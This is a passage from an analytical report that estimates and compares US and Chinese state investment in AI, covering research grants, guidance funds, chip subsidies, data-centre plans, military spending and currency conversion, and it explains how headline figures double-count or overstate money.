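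The government has turned part of this support into shares. In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would invest $8.9 billion for a stake of about 10 per cent. Of this, $5.7 billion came from CHIPS grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion from an award to make secure chips for the military. Adding the Intel stake to the CHIPS subsidies would count at least $5.7 billion twice.

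The 2027 reconciliation request includes $1 billion for a National Security Investment Fund, which would buy additional stakes in industries from critical minerals to AI hardware and reinvest the returns. The Department of War says the fund would need no further appropriations after the first year, so its later investments might never appear as new spending in the budget.

The Pentagon also lends to companies through its Office of Strategic Capital. It requested $20 billion of reconciliation money for 2027 to cover the expected cost of loans, under a law that allows up to $200 billion of lending. The loans could support chip makers, but also mines and missile suppliers. Neither figure has a separate amount for AI.

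### Tax relief

Tax relief is the hardest form of government investment to value. The July 2025 reconciliation law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including servers, from their taxable profits in the first year. It also raised the tax credit for investment in chip factories from 25 to 35 per cent.

Suppose a company buys $10 billion of servers and pays the 21 per cent federal tax on profits. Deducting the full price immediately saves it $2.1 billion in tax in the first year. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save it the same total, at $420 million a year. The company therefore gains only by getting the money sooner, which at an interest rate of 5 per cent is worth about $190 million, or 1.9 per cent of the purchase price.

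If the four largest hyperscalers put $400 billion of their 2026 capex into equipment in the United States, the advantage would be worth about $7.6 billion. The $400 billion is a guess, a little over half of their expected capex. On the same assumptions, the government would collect $67 billion less in the first year and recover that amount over the next four years. Critics of the rule could therefore cite a much larger figure than its defenders.

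Whether this counts as AI investment is debatable, because a bakery can deduct a new oven in the same way. States also offer tax relief specifically for data centres. Virginia's legislative auditors valued the state's sales-tax exemption at $928 million in fiscal 2023. The totals below exclude state tax relief because they cover only the federal government.

### Why Stargate doesn't count

President Trump offered the Stargate data-centre project help with electricity supply and permits but no federal funding. Many people came to think of it as a government programme because he announced it at the White House in January 2025. OpenAI announced that the venture intended to invest $500 billion over four years, with initial equity from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. The money was to come from these companies and from outside investors and lenders.

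The clearest state money among Stargate's first investors came from a foreign investor, MGX, which is backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. The $500 billion was a plan for several years, not money already raised. Oracle's capital expenditure already includes any equipment it buys for the project.

The same caution applies to other investment pledges that companies make alongside the president, such as Apple's February 2025 promise to spend $500 billion in the United States. These pledges can include projects the company had already planned, and they count as government investment only to the extent that public money pays for them.

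### A low and a high total

The low total includes only spending that agencies identify as AI. It leaves out the defence department's research because some of that money probably pays for contracts already in the Brookings count. The high total includes every layer of federal spending with a usable annual figure, even if AI is only part of its purpose.

| Annual amount, $ billion | Low | High | Status |
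|---|---|---|---|
| Non-defence AI research | 3.3 | 3.3 | Approved for fiscal 2025 |
| Defence AI research | – | 0.9 | Approved for fiscal 2025 |
| AI contracts | 2.9 | 2.9 | Obligated, yearly average to March 2026 |
| Other public computing | – | 2.0 | Approved for fiscal 2025 |
| Defence autonomy, including drones | – | 13.4 | Requested for fiscal 2026 |
| Chip manufacturing subsidies | – | 7.8 | Appropriated, average over five years |
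| Faster tax deductions | – | 7.6 | Rough estimate for 2026 |
| Total | 6.2 | 37.9 | |

Overlaps between defence research, contracts and autonomy could inflate the high total by up to $4 billion. Neither total includes federal loans, classified programmes missing from the public figures, or the administration's 2027 request, and neither adds the Intel stake to the CHIPS subsidies. Replacing the 2026 autonomy figure with the full amount requested for drones and AI infrastructure would raise the high total to about $146 billion, but most of the increase is multi-year money that Congress has not approved.

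## Counting Chinese state investment in AI

The Chinese state probably puts between about $8 billion and $60 billion a year into AI. The low figure covers research, military purchases and the government's share of venture investment. Most of the high figure comes from one bank's forecast of state spending on data centres and other equipment. Neither includes loans from state banks, which could add tens of billions at face value.

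The figures vary widely because most of the money passes through funds, banks and companies that also invest in other things. Tracing a single yuan from the state to the company that uses it shows what each figure counts.

### Research grants

Money in the research budget goes through the fewest steps to reach its users. The National Natural Science Foundation awards it to university laboratories, or the Chinese Academy of Sciences passes it to its own institutes, and the researchers spend it on salaries and equipment.

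Chinese state spending on AI is hard to isolate. China Banking News puts the government's 2025 science and technology budget at 1.24 trillion yuan, but that covers every field. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) estimated the AI part from the foundation's information-science spending, the budgets of three AI-focused institutes and a national "megaproject" on AI. It also examined state key laboratories. The two bodies that supervise nearly half of these laboratories budgeted 2.4 billion yuan ($327 million) for their research. If that money were split equally among the laboratories, those working on information and communications technology would receive about $95 million.

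The analysts estimated from these fragments, with low confidence, that China's central government spends several billion dollars a year on AI-related research. They thought this was roughly equal to US civilian spending on AI research, and probably slightly less. The funding they could trace fell until about 2023, but so much data is missing that the decline may not be real.

An older estimate is similar. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a CSET paper by Acharya and Arnold (2019), estimated that Chinese public spending on AI research in 2018 was between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion, including $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion for military research. The paper found that common claims at the time, of tens of billions of dollars a year, were far too high.

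### Guidance funds and their partners

A yuan in a government guidance fund has further to travel. The largest new one is the national venture capital guidance fund, which the government announced in March 2025 with a target of 1 trillion yuan. The business reporter 姚 (2026), in *一周产业基金｜京津冀基金与九只子基金达成合作意向*, describes how it works:

1. The central treasury puts 100 billion yuan into the national fund.
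2. The national fund invests in three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. Each has more than 50 billion yuan.
3. The regional funds plan to back more than 600 smaller funds, which buy stakes in young companies.

The trillion yuan is the total expected by the end from all contributors. A tenth comes from the treasury, and the rest from local governments, state-owned companies, banks and private investors, who add money over time.

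All three regional funds existed by July 2026. The one for the Beijing area had reached preliminary agreements with the managers of nine smaller funds, and it can also invest in companies directly. The regional funds have at least 150 billion yuan in capital, so up to 85 per cent of the target may still have to come from other investors. The fund as a whole will run for twenty years and supports quantum science, new forms of energy and other fields as well as AI.

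The outside investors in such funds are often state bodies themselves. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *China's private equity and venture capital fundraising jumps 79.8% in H1*, report that these funds raised 559 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, 74 per cent of it from state-backed investors. That share is about 414 billion yuan, or $61 billion, and covers all industries.

The most detailed figures for AI alone come from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The paper matched records of Chinese venture deals to AI companies and found that government funds had invested $184 billion in 9,623 firms between 2000 and 2023. Most of the deals took place after 2012. Recorded Future spread the whole sum over 2013 to 2023, which gives $16.7 billion a year, but warned that the paper defined AI companies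 very broadly. Another dataset Recorded Future used covers only 2,100 Chinese AI companies.

The $16.7 billion also includes money from the funds' outside investors. If government sponsors supplied 20 to 30 per cent, the share they commonly aim for, they contributed $3.3 billion to $5.0 billion a year. If state-backed investors of every kind supplied 74 per cent, as they did across all industries in early 2026, they contributed about $12 billion a year.

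### The Big Fund

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, buys stakes in chip companies. Its third phase, set up in May 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, then worth about $47.5 billion. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder. Six big state banks, which are funded partly by household deposits, promised 114 billion yuan, a third of the total.

Registered capital is money that shareholders have committed and can pay in over several years. It doesn't show how much the fund has passed on to chip companies, and many of those companies make chips for cars and phones.

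In January 2025 two state-backed investors set up a separate National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund with an initial 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) of registered capital. It is the only large national fund specifically for AI. One of the two investors was the third Big Fund, so adding the two funds' capital to get 404 billion yuan counts some of the money twice.

### State banks

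In the same month, Bank of China, one of the six, announced at least 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) of financial support for AI companies and their suppliers over five years. Much of this will presumably be loans, which cost the state far less than their face value. If the whole trillion were on loan at two percentage points below the commercial rate, the subsidy would be worth 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) a year, plus any losses from defaults.

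China's central bank supports such lending by lending cheaply to banks that fund technology firms. Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* reports that this programme totals 1.2 trillion yuan, with an interest rate of 1.25 per cent. It also reports that small and medium-sized technology companies had 3.63 trillion yuan of outstanding bank loans at the end of 2025. Both figures cover all kinds of technology, and they overlap because banks can use the central bank's money to make loans counted in the second.

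### Telecoms companies

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom build many of China's data centres. The state controls all three, but a yuan that China Unicom spends on servers may have come from a customer's phone bill. That yuan counts as state investment if the count includes everything state-owned firms spend, but not if it includes only money from the treasury.

China Unicom has been moving its spending from phone networks to computing. The South China Morning Post's *China Unicom boosts computing power investment in 2025 amid AI rush* (2025) reports that its total capital spending fell by 17 per cent in 2024, while its spending on computing power rose by 19 per cent. For 2025, the company budgeted 55 billion yuan in total capital spending and planned to increase spending on computing power by another 28 per cent.

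Researchers at Renmin University expected the three state-owned telecoms companies and the big private technology firms, such as Alibaba and Tencent, to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, 58 per cent more than in 2024, according to China Banking News. Because the total combines the two groups, it doesn't show how much either would invest.

### Local subsidies

Cities and provinces offer cheap land and electricity, set up companies to build computing centres, and issue computing vouchers, which pay part of a firm's bill for rented computing power. A start-up with a bill of 1 million yuan might pay 600,000 and cover the rest with a voucher. If the city that issues the voucher also owns the computing centre through an investment company, adding the voucher to the construction cost would count part of the money twice, because income from vouchers helps to pay off the building.

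Local governments have often borrowed for their projects through companies they own, which kept the debt out of their budgets. *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites official figures for this hidden debt of 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 and 6.5 trillion at the end of 2025. Beijing has been swapping it for official bonds, so the fall doesn't mean local governments have paid off the difference. The debt covers roads, housing and much else, and nobody has published how much of it paid for computing centres.

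### Military purchases

The Chinese military buys AI from state-owned arms makers, research institutes and private companies. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, CSET, 2021) studied 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 in the military's published procurement records. It estimated that the military spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems.

This is the best public figure, but it is old and probably too low because, like the American contract counts, it misses secret purchases and AI inside larger weapons. It covers only purchases, so it has to be added to any estimate of military AI research.

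### What became of the 2 trillion yuan plan

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that officials were drafting a plan to spend around 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. State telecoms companies would run most of them, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, and the rest from bank loans and private capital. The plan didn't include spending by private firms such as Alibaba. Bloomberg's unnamed sources stressed that talks were at an early stage.

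A day later, Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out that officials had used the same number in January 2025, when they projected that building national data infrastructure would "drive" total investment of about 2 trillion yuan over five years. Total investment can include private money, so the old number was a forecast for the whole economy. The new claim in Bloomberg's report seems to be that the state would supply most of the money.

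Officials have since published larger numbers and at least three policy documents:

- On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, said it expected 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying that this would rely mainly on investment by enterprises.
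- In September the industry ministry published a plan for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure over the same years, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026). It aims to raise the country's AI computing capacity from 2,180 exaflops in June 2026 to 9,800 by 2030. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.)
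- In October the Communist Party leadership and the cabinet issued guidelines calling for an integrated national computing network, Ginger River's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* reports.
- In late November three agencies issued a joint roadmap. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, is the source for *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026), which describes targets for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

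The government has decided to build the network, but it doesn't appear to have confirmed that 2 trillion yuan will come from the state. The 4 trillion and 3.8 trillion yuan figures overlap heavily because both cover data centres in the same five years. Adding them to Bloomberg's figure would give nearly 10 trillion yuan for what is largely one building programme.

"Mainly enterprises" is compatible with a large state role, because state-owned companies such as China Mobile are also enterprises. If Bloomberg's 2 trillion yuan is part of the planning agency's 4 trillion, the state and its companies would supply up to half the investment, or about $59 billion a year.

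Some evidence suggests that little of this money had reached suppliers by the middle of 2026. InnoLight is a leading Chinese maker of the optical parts that connect AI servers. In the first half of the year, its revenue grew 210 per cent outside mainland China but only 8 per cent within it, according to Lee's article *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. This evidence is limited because it covers only one supplier, and state data centres may buy from its competitors, but a government building boom as large as the headlines suggest should have raised InnoLight's mainland sales by more than this.

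| State vehicle | Headline, billion yuan | What the headline measures | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Big Fund | 344 | Registered capital, for chips | Set up in May 2024 |
| National AI industry fund | 60 | Initial registered capital | Set up in January 2025 |
| Venture guidance fund | 1,000 | Target, with 100 from the treasury | Regional funds choosing managers in July 2026 |
| Bank of China's AI plan | 1,000 | Planned financial support over five years | Announced in January 2025 |
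| Data-centre plan | 2,000 | Reported plan for five years | In early talks in June 2026 |

The headline figures add up to about 4.4 trillion yuan, or roughly $650 billion. That total mixes shares, loans, targets and a draft, covers periods of five to twenty years, and includes some of the money twice.

### The largest estimate

Most claims of very high Chinese state spending are based on a Bank of America estimate. In June 2025 the bank forecast that AI capex in China would reach 600 billion to 700 billion yuan that year, according to Fintech News Hong Kong's *China's AI Capex to Hit 700 Billion Yuan in 2025* (2025). Tech Wire Asia (2025) gives the same forecast as $84 billion to $98 billion, with $56 billion from the government and $24 billion from internet companies. The government's share would be 57 to 67 per cent, depending on the total. Much of the remainder may come from state telecoms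 companies, which would make the state's share higher.

People now quote the $56 billion as though China had spent it. It was a forecast, made halfway through the year.

At the bank's exchange rate, $56 billion is 400 billion yuan, exactly the yearly average of the 2 trillion yuan that officials had projected for data infrastructure over five years. This may be a coincidence, but if the bank's analysts took their figure from that projection, they counted investment from all sources as government money, and the true state share is lower.

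| Estimate | Period | What it counts | $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, military contracts | 2020 | Purchases of AI-related equipment | more than 1.6 |
| CSET, public research | 2018 | Civilian and military AI research | 2.0–8.4 |
| Recorded Future | early 2020s | Central government's civilian AI research | "several" |
| Beraja and colleagues | 2013–2023 | Investment by government venture funds | 16.7 |
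| Bank of America | 2025 | Government's part of AI capex (forecast) | 56 |

The low total of $8 billion consists of $3 billion for civilian research, $1.6 billion for military purchases and $3.3 billion for the government sponsors' share of venture investment. The high total of about $60 billion includes the same research and military purchases but replaces the venture investment with Bank of America's forecast of $56 billion, because the forecast may already include some of what the funds pay for. Both totals combine figures from different years, so they give only the order of magnitude.

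### A trillion yuan or a billion?

The estimates disagree mostly because they count different things, and a few of these choices combined can change the total enormously. For example, the venture guidance fund's trillion yuan is 50 billion yuan a year when spread evenly over its twenty-year life. If a fifth of the investments go to AI companies, which is only a guess, the AI part is 10 billion yuan a year. The treasury supplies a tenth of the money, so it would contribute 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) a year to AI through this fund, a thousandth of the headline figure.

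Both numbers are correct. The larger is the total the fund may eventually mobilise for all kinds of technology, and the smaller is the average amount of public money spent on AI each year.

Some announced totals also include money that officials hope a fund will attract. In March 2026 the head of the planning agency announced a national fund for mergers and acquisitions that should "guide and leverage" more than 1 trillion yuan from various sources, according to Xinhua's *China to set up national M&A fund to support venture capital investment* (2026).

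Counting the same yuan at several levels of government overstates state investment, whereas leaving budgets out understates it. If the treasury gives 1 yuan to the national fund, which passes it to a regional fund, which passes it to a smaller fund, all three funds can report 1 yuan of capital. A researcher who adds up fund announcements would count 3 yuan. Statistics on private investment can count the same yuan a fourth time. Recorded Future suspects that the usual figures for private AI investment in China include stakes bought by guidance funds, which would make China's private sector look larger than it is.

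Estimates based on contracts and grants tend to be too low because much of the spending isn't visible. The AI megaproject published no usable figure for 2019, military research is mostly secret, and local governments don't report their AI subsidies in one place. Estimates based on announcements tend to be too high. The true figure for most years is probably closer to the lower estimates, at least for money the state has already paid out, but data centre construction since 2025 may be raising it quickly.

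### Empty racks in Ulanqab

In October 2026 President Xi Jinping visited Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with a cluster of data centres, and warned local officials against copying one another. 曾 (2026), in *習近平視察內蒙古 算力產業罕見示警盲目內捲*, reports that Xi's greatest worry was disorderly development, in which everyone rushes into an industry and then rushes out. 曾 also reports that Ulanqab, a city of fewer than 2 million people, has plans for nearly 90 data centres.

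Ulanqab's population is a poor measure of waste, because the data centres there serve customers in Beijing and elsewhere. The centres are drawn by the cool climate and plentiful renewable power. A commentary in *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Communist Party's training school, provides better evidence. According to the Korea Times, it found that companies backed by local governments had bought low-end and mid-range chips that can't keep up with newer AI models, without properly assessing what customers needed, and that advanced computing power remained scarce.

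According to the commentary, 71.4 per cent of data-centre racks across the country were in use at the end of June 2026, so more than a quarter stood empty. This figure covers data centres of every kind, and the research firm SemiAnalysis found that many older ones are physically unsuitable for AI servers and expensive to convert. Many of the empty racks may therefore date from before the AI boom. Others may be in new data centres that have not had time to find tenants, since China's AI computing capacity rose by 177 per cent in the year to June.

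The occupancy rate could also understate waste, because a rack counts as occupied even if its chips are idle. A local company can raise the rate by filling its own racks with unsuitable chips.

Beijing's answer is to connect the centres, so that a company in Shanghai can use idle machines in Inner Mongolia, though this wouldn't make the chips themselves more powerful. Schaefer, in *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on China's new five-year plan, explains that the plan directs work to underused data centres and aims to stop local officials from wasting money on badly planned ones. Liu Yunjie, a network scientist whose article Ginger River summarises, cites tests in which training an AI model across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98 per cent as efficient as training it at one site. Liu is campaigning for this network, so these results need independent confirmation.

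### Companies and laboratories that did well

The study that produced the $184 billion figure also provides the best evidence that state money can work. Beraja and colleagues found that government funds picked companies that at first looked weaker than those private funds picked, for instance in their software output, but later grew faster. Private investors tended to follow the government funds into the same firms. This suggests that officials found promising companies that private investors had overlooked, often outside the richest cities.

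The success of state-backed companies could have a less flattering explanation. Companies that start from a low base can grow quickly without becoming important, and a local government that owns part of a company can become its customer. Private investors may follow the state because they expect government contracts. The companies would then do well, but taxpayers would have paid for both the investment and the sales.

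In chips, the Big Fund owned minority stakes in at least 74 Chinese companies by early 2023, including SMIC and Hua Hong, two of the country's largest manufacturers. Recorded Future expected China to become the world's largest source of wafer manufacturing by 2026, with these two and other Big Fund companies leading the growth. Most of that capacity is for less advanced chips. In May 2026, nine types of Chinese AI chip passed an official security review. This opened the way for sales to sensitive customers, though such reviews don't test how well a chip trains models.

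Share prices are a poor guide to these companies' success because they partly reflect the political support investors expect the companies to receive. Hua Hong's shares fell 17.3 per cent in one day in November 2026, after the authorities announced an investigation of Shanghai's party chief, Chen Jining. The notice named no companies, and technology shares were falling across Asia, but the asset manager KraneShares thought the investigation had contributed to the losses because Chen had supported the city's technology industry.

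State research institutes have a clearer record. Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded only in 2020 and almost certainly state-affiliated, had 141 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, between 2021 and 2024, the eleventh most of any institution. Tsinghua University, which is also public, came first with 643. Paper counts measure quantity more than importance, but acceptance by a conference with strict outside reviewers is better evidence than a government progress report.

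### The case for spending more

A 2026 commentary in Caixin Global argues that China invests too little in AI. Companies bear the high cost of chips and electricity, but many of the benefits go to other businesses that use AI to become more productive, so private investors spend less than would be best for society. In the United States, exuberant stock market investors make up for this by funding huge losses. Investors in China are more cautious, the property slump has weakened demand, and cheap labour gives companies less reason to automate. The commentary concludes that the state should fill the gap through its investment funds and banks, even if this duplicates some projects. Reuters' *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* also warns that China may be spending too little to make frontier breakthroughs.

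The first part of this argument is sound, since governments commonly fund research for the same reason, but it is less convincing as a case for more data centres. American export controls limit the supply of advanced chips, as the commentary acknowledges, and a larger budget doesn't remove that limit. If a hundred cities get more money and compete for the same scarce chips, they will either pay higher prices or buy the weaker chips that *Study Times* criticises.

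The other difficulty is demand. Lee argues that state capital can fund AI services but can't guarantee that customers will pay for them. China's cloud companies earn 90 to 95 per cent of their revenue at home, where they compete fiercely on price, and few people pay for the leading chatbots. Funding a data centre doesn't create paying customers. Computing vouchers might increase demand because they go to firms that already have a use for the machines, although a firm that pays only part of the bill will also buy computing power it values at less than the full cost.

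China can waste money on AI while still spending too little on it. It is short of advanced chips and paying customers, but local officials find it easiest to build data centres. Extra money is therefore likely to achieve more if it goes to chip research or to users than to another computing centre, unless the centre already has suitable chips and customers waiting.

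## Comparing US and Chinese state investment

The Chinese state probably invests more in AI each year than the US government does, mainly because it buys stakes in companies and builds data centres. It does not clearly spend more on research or military AI. When private money is included, the US invests more, because American companies outspend Chinese ones by hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

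Strict counts give about $8 billion a year for China and $6 billion for the United States. Generous counts give about $60 billion and $38 billion. Comparing a strict count for one country with a generous count for the other can therefore make the US government appear to spend almost five times as much as China's, or China's appear to spend almost ten times as much as the US government. Several well-known comparisons contain a milder form of this mismatch.

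### Recorded Future and the guidance funds

Recorded Future's analysts judged in 2025 that Chinese government-led funding for AI "likely exceeds" federal and state funding in the United States. Their comparison left out military spending. They put US federal spending on civilian AI research at $2.8 billion for fiscal 2025 and thought the Chinese central government probably spent less. China's lead came entirely from government guidance funds, which invest about $16.7 billion a year in AI companies, broadly defined. The analysts doubted that American states came close to this, citing New York's Empire AI consortium, which had received $565 million from public and private sources.

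Counting only the government sponsors' usual share of this money leaves $3.3 billion to $5.0 billion a year. Whether China still invests more than the US depends on the US lead in central government funding, which the analysts describe as small in one place and as up to several billion dollars a year in another. Their conclusion that China invests more holds if the lead is small, but if it is $3 billion or more, the two countries are roughly level, and tax relief from American states, such as Virginia's for data centres, could put the US ahead.

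Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, used a different method and reached a similar figure for the funds. They found 48 guidance funds that might invest in AI, with combined targets of $628 billion, and assumed that the funds had raised a third of that. If the funds invested a fifth of their capital each year, as China's big chip fund had done, they would have put about $40 billion into companies in 2018. Using a generous guess at AI's share, Acharya and Arnold estimated that $2 billion to $8 billion of this went to AI, but they suspected that the real figure was lower.

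They also objected to comparing guidance funds with American research grants at all. A guidance fund buys shares, as a venture capitalist does, so a fair comparison would include American venture capital. That objection is sound when comparing how much money each country's AI companies receive, but weaker when comparing what each state contributes, because public money used to buy shares is still public money.

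The same problem affects two figures in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The US government put about $20.4 billion into AI-related contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while Chinese guidance funds invested $184 billion between 2000 and 2023. Chinese state investment is between 1.8 and 2.7 times as large as US investment if only the government sponsors' share of the funds is counted, and nine times as large if the full $184 billion is counted.

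### A $70 billion rumour and its correction

In 2018 a US Air Force general, VeraLinn Jamieson, estimated that Chinese spending on AI systems would grow from $12 billion in 2017 to at least $70 billion by 2020. She published no method and didn't say that the money came from the government, but commentators compared her estimate with the $4 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research.

MIT Technology Review challenged the figure with a chart comparing Acharya and Arnold's estimates of Chinese AI research spending in 2018 with US plans for fiscal 2020, using data from Bloomberg Government. It concluded that China spent far less than people in Washington believed, and that the United States might be ahead in military AI.

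The first conclusion is much safer, because even the top of Acharya and Arnold's range, $8.4 billion, is far below $70 billion. The military comparison depends on which year's US figure is used. Bloomberg Government put the Pentagon's AI research at about $1.4 billion in fiscal 2019, compared with the $4 billion planned for 2020. The 2019 figure is closer in time to the Chinese estimate and falls in the middle of its range of $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion.

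The Chinese military range is also extremely rough. Its upper end assumes that all the science spending missing from the finance ministry's detailed accounts was military, that 60 per cent of this went on research, and that a tenth of that research was on AI. MIT Technology Review later amended its article to be more cautious about military spending. Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) warned in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* that Chinese figures may be too vague about timing, sources and purpose for any credible comparison with US federal spending.

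### Does China's military devote ten times the share?

Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, told lawmakers in 2023 that China's military spent 1 to 2 per cent of its budget on AI, while the Pentagon spent 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, according to Defense One (2023).

The probable source is CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, which put Chinese military spending on AI at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year, or 0.8 to 1.3 per cent of an official budget of $209 billion. It cited estimates of $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for the Pentagon's AI spending in 2020, or 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of a budget of roughly $700 billion.

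But CSET also cited another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion of Pentagon spending on unmanned and autonomous systems, which Wang's percentage leaves out. The Chinese figure includes such systems, and 35 per cent of the Chinese contracts that CSET classified as AI were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles. Counting them for the United States as well raises the American share to between 0.4 and 0.7 per cent, which reduces China's share from ten times the American one to about twice. The Pentagon probably spent more in dollars, though CSET judged the two militaries to be about level.

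The Chinese share is uncertain too. CSET's researchers found that 1.9 per cent of public military contracts, by number, concerned AI, and applied that percentage to an equipment budget of about $86 billion to get $1.6 billion. This assumes that AI contracts were worth as much on average as other contracts. The AI contracts with a published price averaged $240,000, so the method overstates spending if other contracts were typically larger. CSET still regards $1.6 billion as a minimum because of secret purchases.

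There is no newer estimate of Chinese military spending on AI, but The Star's *The AI race* (2026) has budget figures that update the American share. The Pentagon's AI research made up 0.1 per cent of its roughly $850 billion budget in 2025. Adding every federal AI contract, including civilian ones, raises the share to 0.4 per cent. The $13.4 billion requested for autonomous systems in 2026, mostly for drones, would be 1.5 per cent of that year's $901 billion budget. Wang's tenfold gap therefore appears only when the comparison counts drones as AI spending for China but not for the United States.

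### The comparison by layer

The table separates the main kinds of state investment. A dash means no comparable figure exists for 2025, and the last column gives the nearest Chinese substitute.

| $ billion a year | US, 2025 | China, 2025 | Nearest other figure for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian research | 2.8–3.3 | "several" | 1.7–5.7 (2018) |
| Military research and purchases | 0.9–3.8 | – | 1.6–2.7 (2018–2020) |
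| Chip manufacturing | 7.8 (five-year average) | – | 9.5 (assumed pace of the third Big Fund) |
| Equity funds | – | – | 3.3–12 (average, 2013–2023) |
| Computing infrastructure | 0.4–2.4 | 56 (forecast) | – |

The rows overlap. About $0.4 billion of US spending on computing infrastructure also counts as AI research, and the upper military figure includes civilian agencies' contracts. The chip row covers all chips, not only those for AI.

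China leads in equity funds. The US government has a large stake in Intel, but China's funds have bought stakes in thousands of AI companies. China also leads in computing infrastructure. Even a tenth of the $56 billion forecast for China would be more than twice the highest US figure.

The United States probably spends slightly more than China on civilian research in dollar terms. But salaries take up a large part of research budgets, and Chinese researchers are generally paid less, so China may be funding more research with less money.

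Neither government clearly invests more in military AI or chips. The latest estimates of Chinese military AI spending are at least five years old, and nobody outside either government can count the secret programmes. If China's third Big Fund invests a fifth of its $47.5 billion each year, as an earlier phase did, it will spend $9.5 billion a year on chips, close to the average annual US subsidy. This comparison excludes Chinese local governments' support and the US tax credit for chip factories.

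### Converting 2 trillion yuan into dollars

The data-centre plan that Bloomberg reported comes to 2 trillion yuan over five years, while the Pentagon's 2027 request for AI infrastructure is $46 billion. The two figures are in different currencies and cover different periods.

The first step is to find the yearly amount:

2,000 billion yuan ÷ 5 = 400 billion yuan a year

Xinhua converted 4 trillion yuan to $589.2 billion at the end of July 2026, which implies a market exchange rate of 6.79 yuan to the dollar:

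400 billion yuan ÷ 6.79 = $58.9 billion a year

For purchasing power parity (PPP), recent estimates of China's GDP imply a rate of roughly 3.5 yuan to the dollar:

400 billion yuan ÷ 3.5 = $114 billion a year

The PPP figure is almost twice as high because many things are cheaper in China, so it is suitable for spending on buildings and wages. The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров, чтобы вытеснить Nvidia*, a Russian account of Bloomberg's report, says that data centres cost less in China because labour, components and construction are cheaper.

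Converting at the PPP rate overstates Chinese spending on imported chips, because low Chinese wages don't reduce their price. A Chinese buyer needs about 204,000 yuan to pay for a $30,000 chip, but the PPP rate would count that payment as $58,000 of investment.

Neither the market rate nor the PPP rate works well for Chinese-made chips, which would supply most of this network. If a Chinese chip costs the same as an American one at the market rate but has half the computing power, each yuan spent on it buys half as much computing as the market rate suggests. A PPP conversion would then move the figure in the wrong direction.

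A mixed conversion, which applies purchasing power parity (PPP) only to data centres, is more realistic. If the Chinese plan had the same split as Alphabet's recent spending, with 65 per cent for equipment and 35 per cent for data centres, it would be worth about $78 billion a year by this method.

The Pentagon's $46 billion is also for a multi-year effort, according to MeriTalk, which gives no end date. Spread over five years, it would average $9.2 billion a year, and the Chinese plan's annual spending would be more than six times as large at the market rate and about twelve times at PPP. Comparing one year of the Chinese plan with the whole American request would reduce the market-rate ratio to 1.3.

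Neither government has secured all this money. Including the power grid could raise the Chinese total to at least 5 trillion yuan, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Avcioglu (2026) in *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*. Much of the extra investment would go to electricity rather than AI.

### Private money

Private investment gives the United States a far larger advantage than any government programme gives China. The first row below comes from Stanford HAI, and the others from Capital Group's *U.S. vs. China*, which excludes government spending.

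| $ billion | US | China | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 | 274 |
| Hyperscaler capex, 2025 | 425 | 57 | 7.5 | 368 |
| Hyperscaler capex, 2026 (forecast) | 791 | 118 | 6.7 | 673 |

The investment and capex rows overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. Chinese capex is growing faster than US capex in percentage terms, but the dollar gap between them is growing by more than $300 billion in a year.

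Capital Group's Chinese forecast may be too high. According to Lee, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 64.7 billion yuan (about $9.5 billion) on capex in the first quarter of 2026. Alibaba alone spent about $10 billion in the second quarter. Chinese companies would have to average almost $30 billion a quarter to reach $118 billion for the year, so TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and any other companies in the count would have to spend heavily.

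### Why funding rounds understate China

The American advantage in 2025 was 23 times when measured by funding rounds, but 7.5 times when measured by capital expenditure. One reason is that the two countries' AI developers pay for their work differently. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies that raise money from investors. Together with xAI, they raised about $172 billion in the first quarter of 2026, Lee reports. Alibaba develops its Qwen models inside a large existing business, so much of its AI spending never appears as a funding round. Alibaba also raised about $10.2 billion for AI development by selling shares, but because it is a listed company, private investment statistics would normally leave out the sale.

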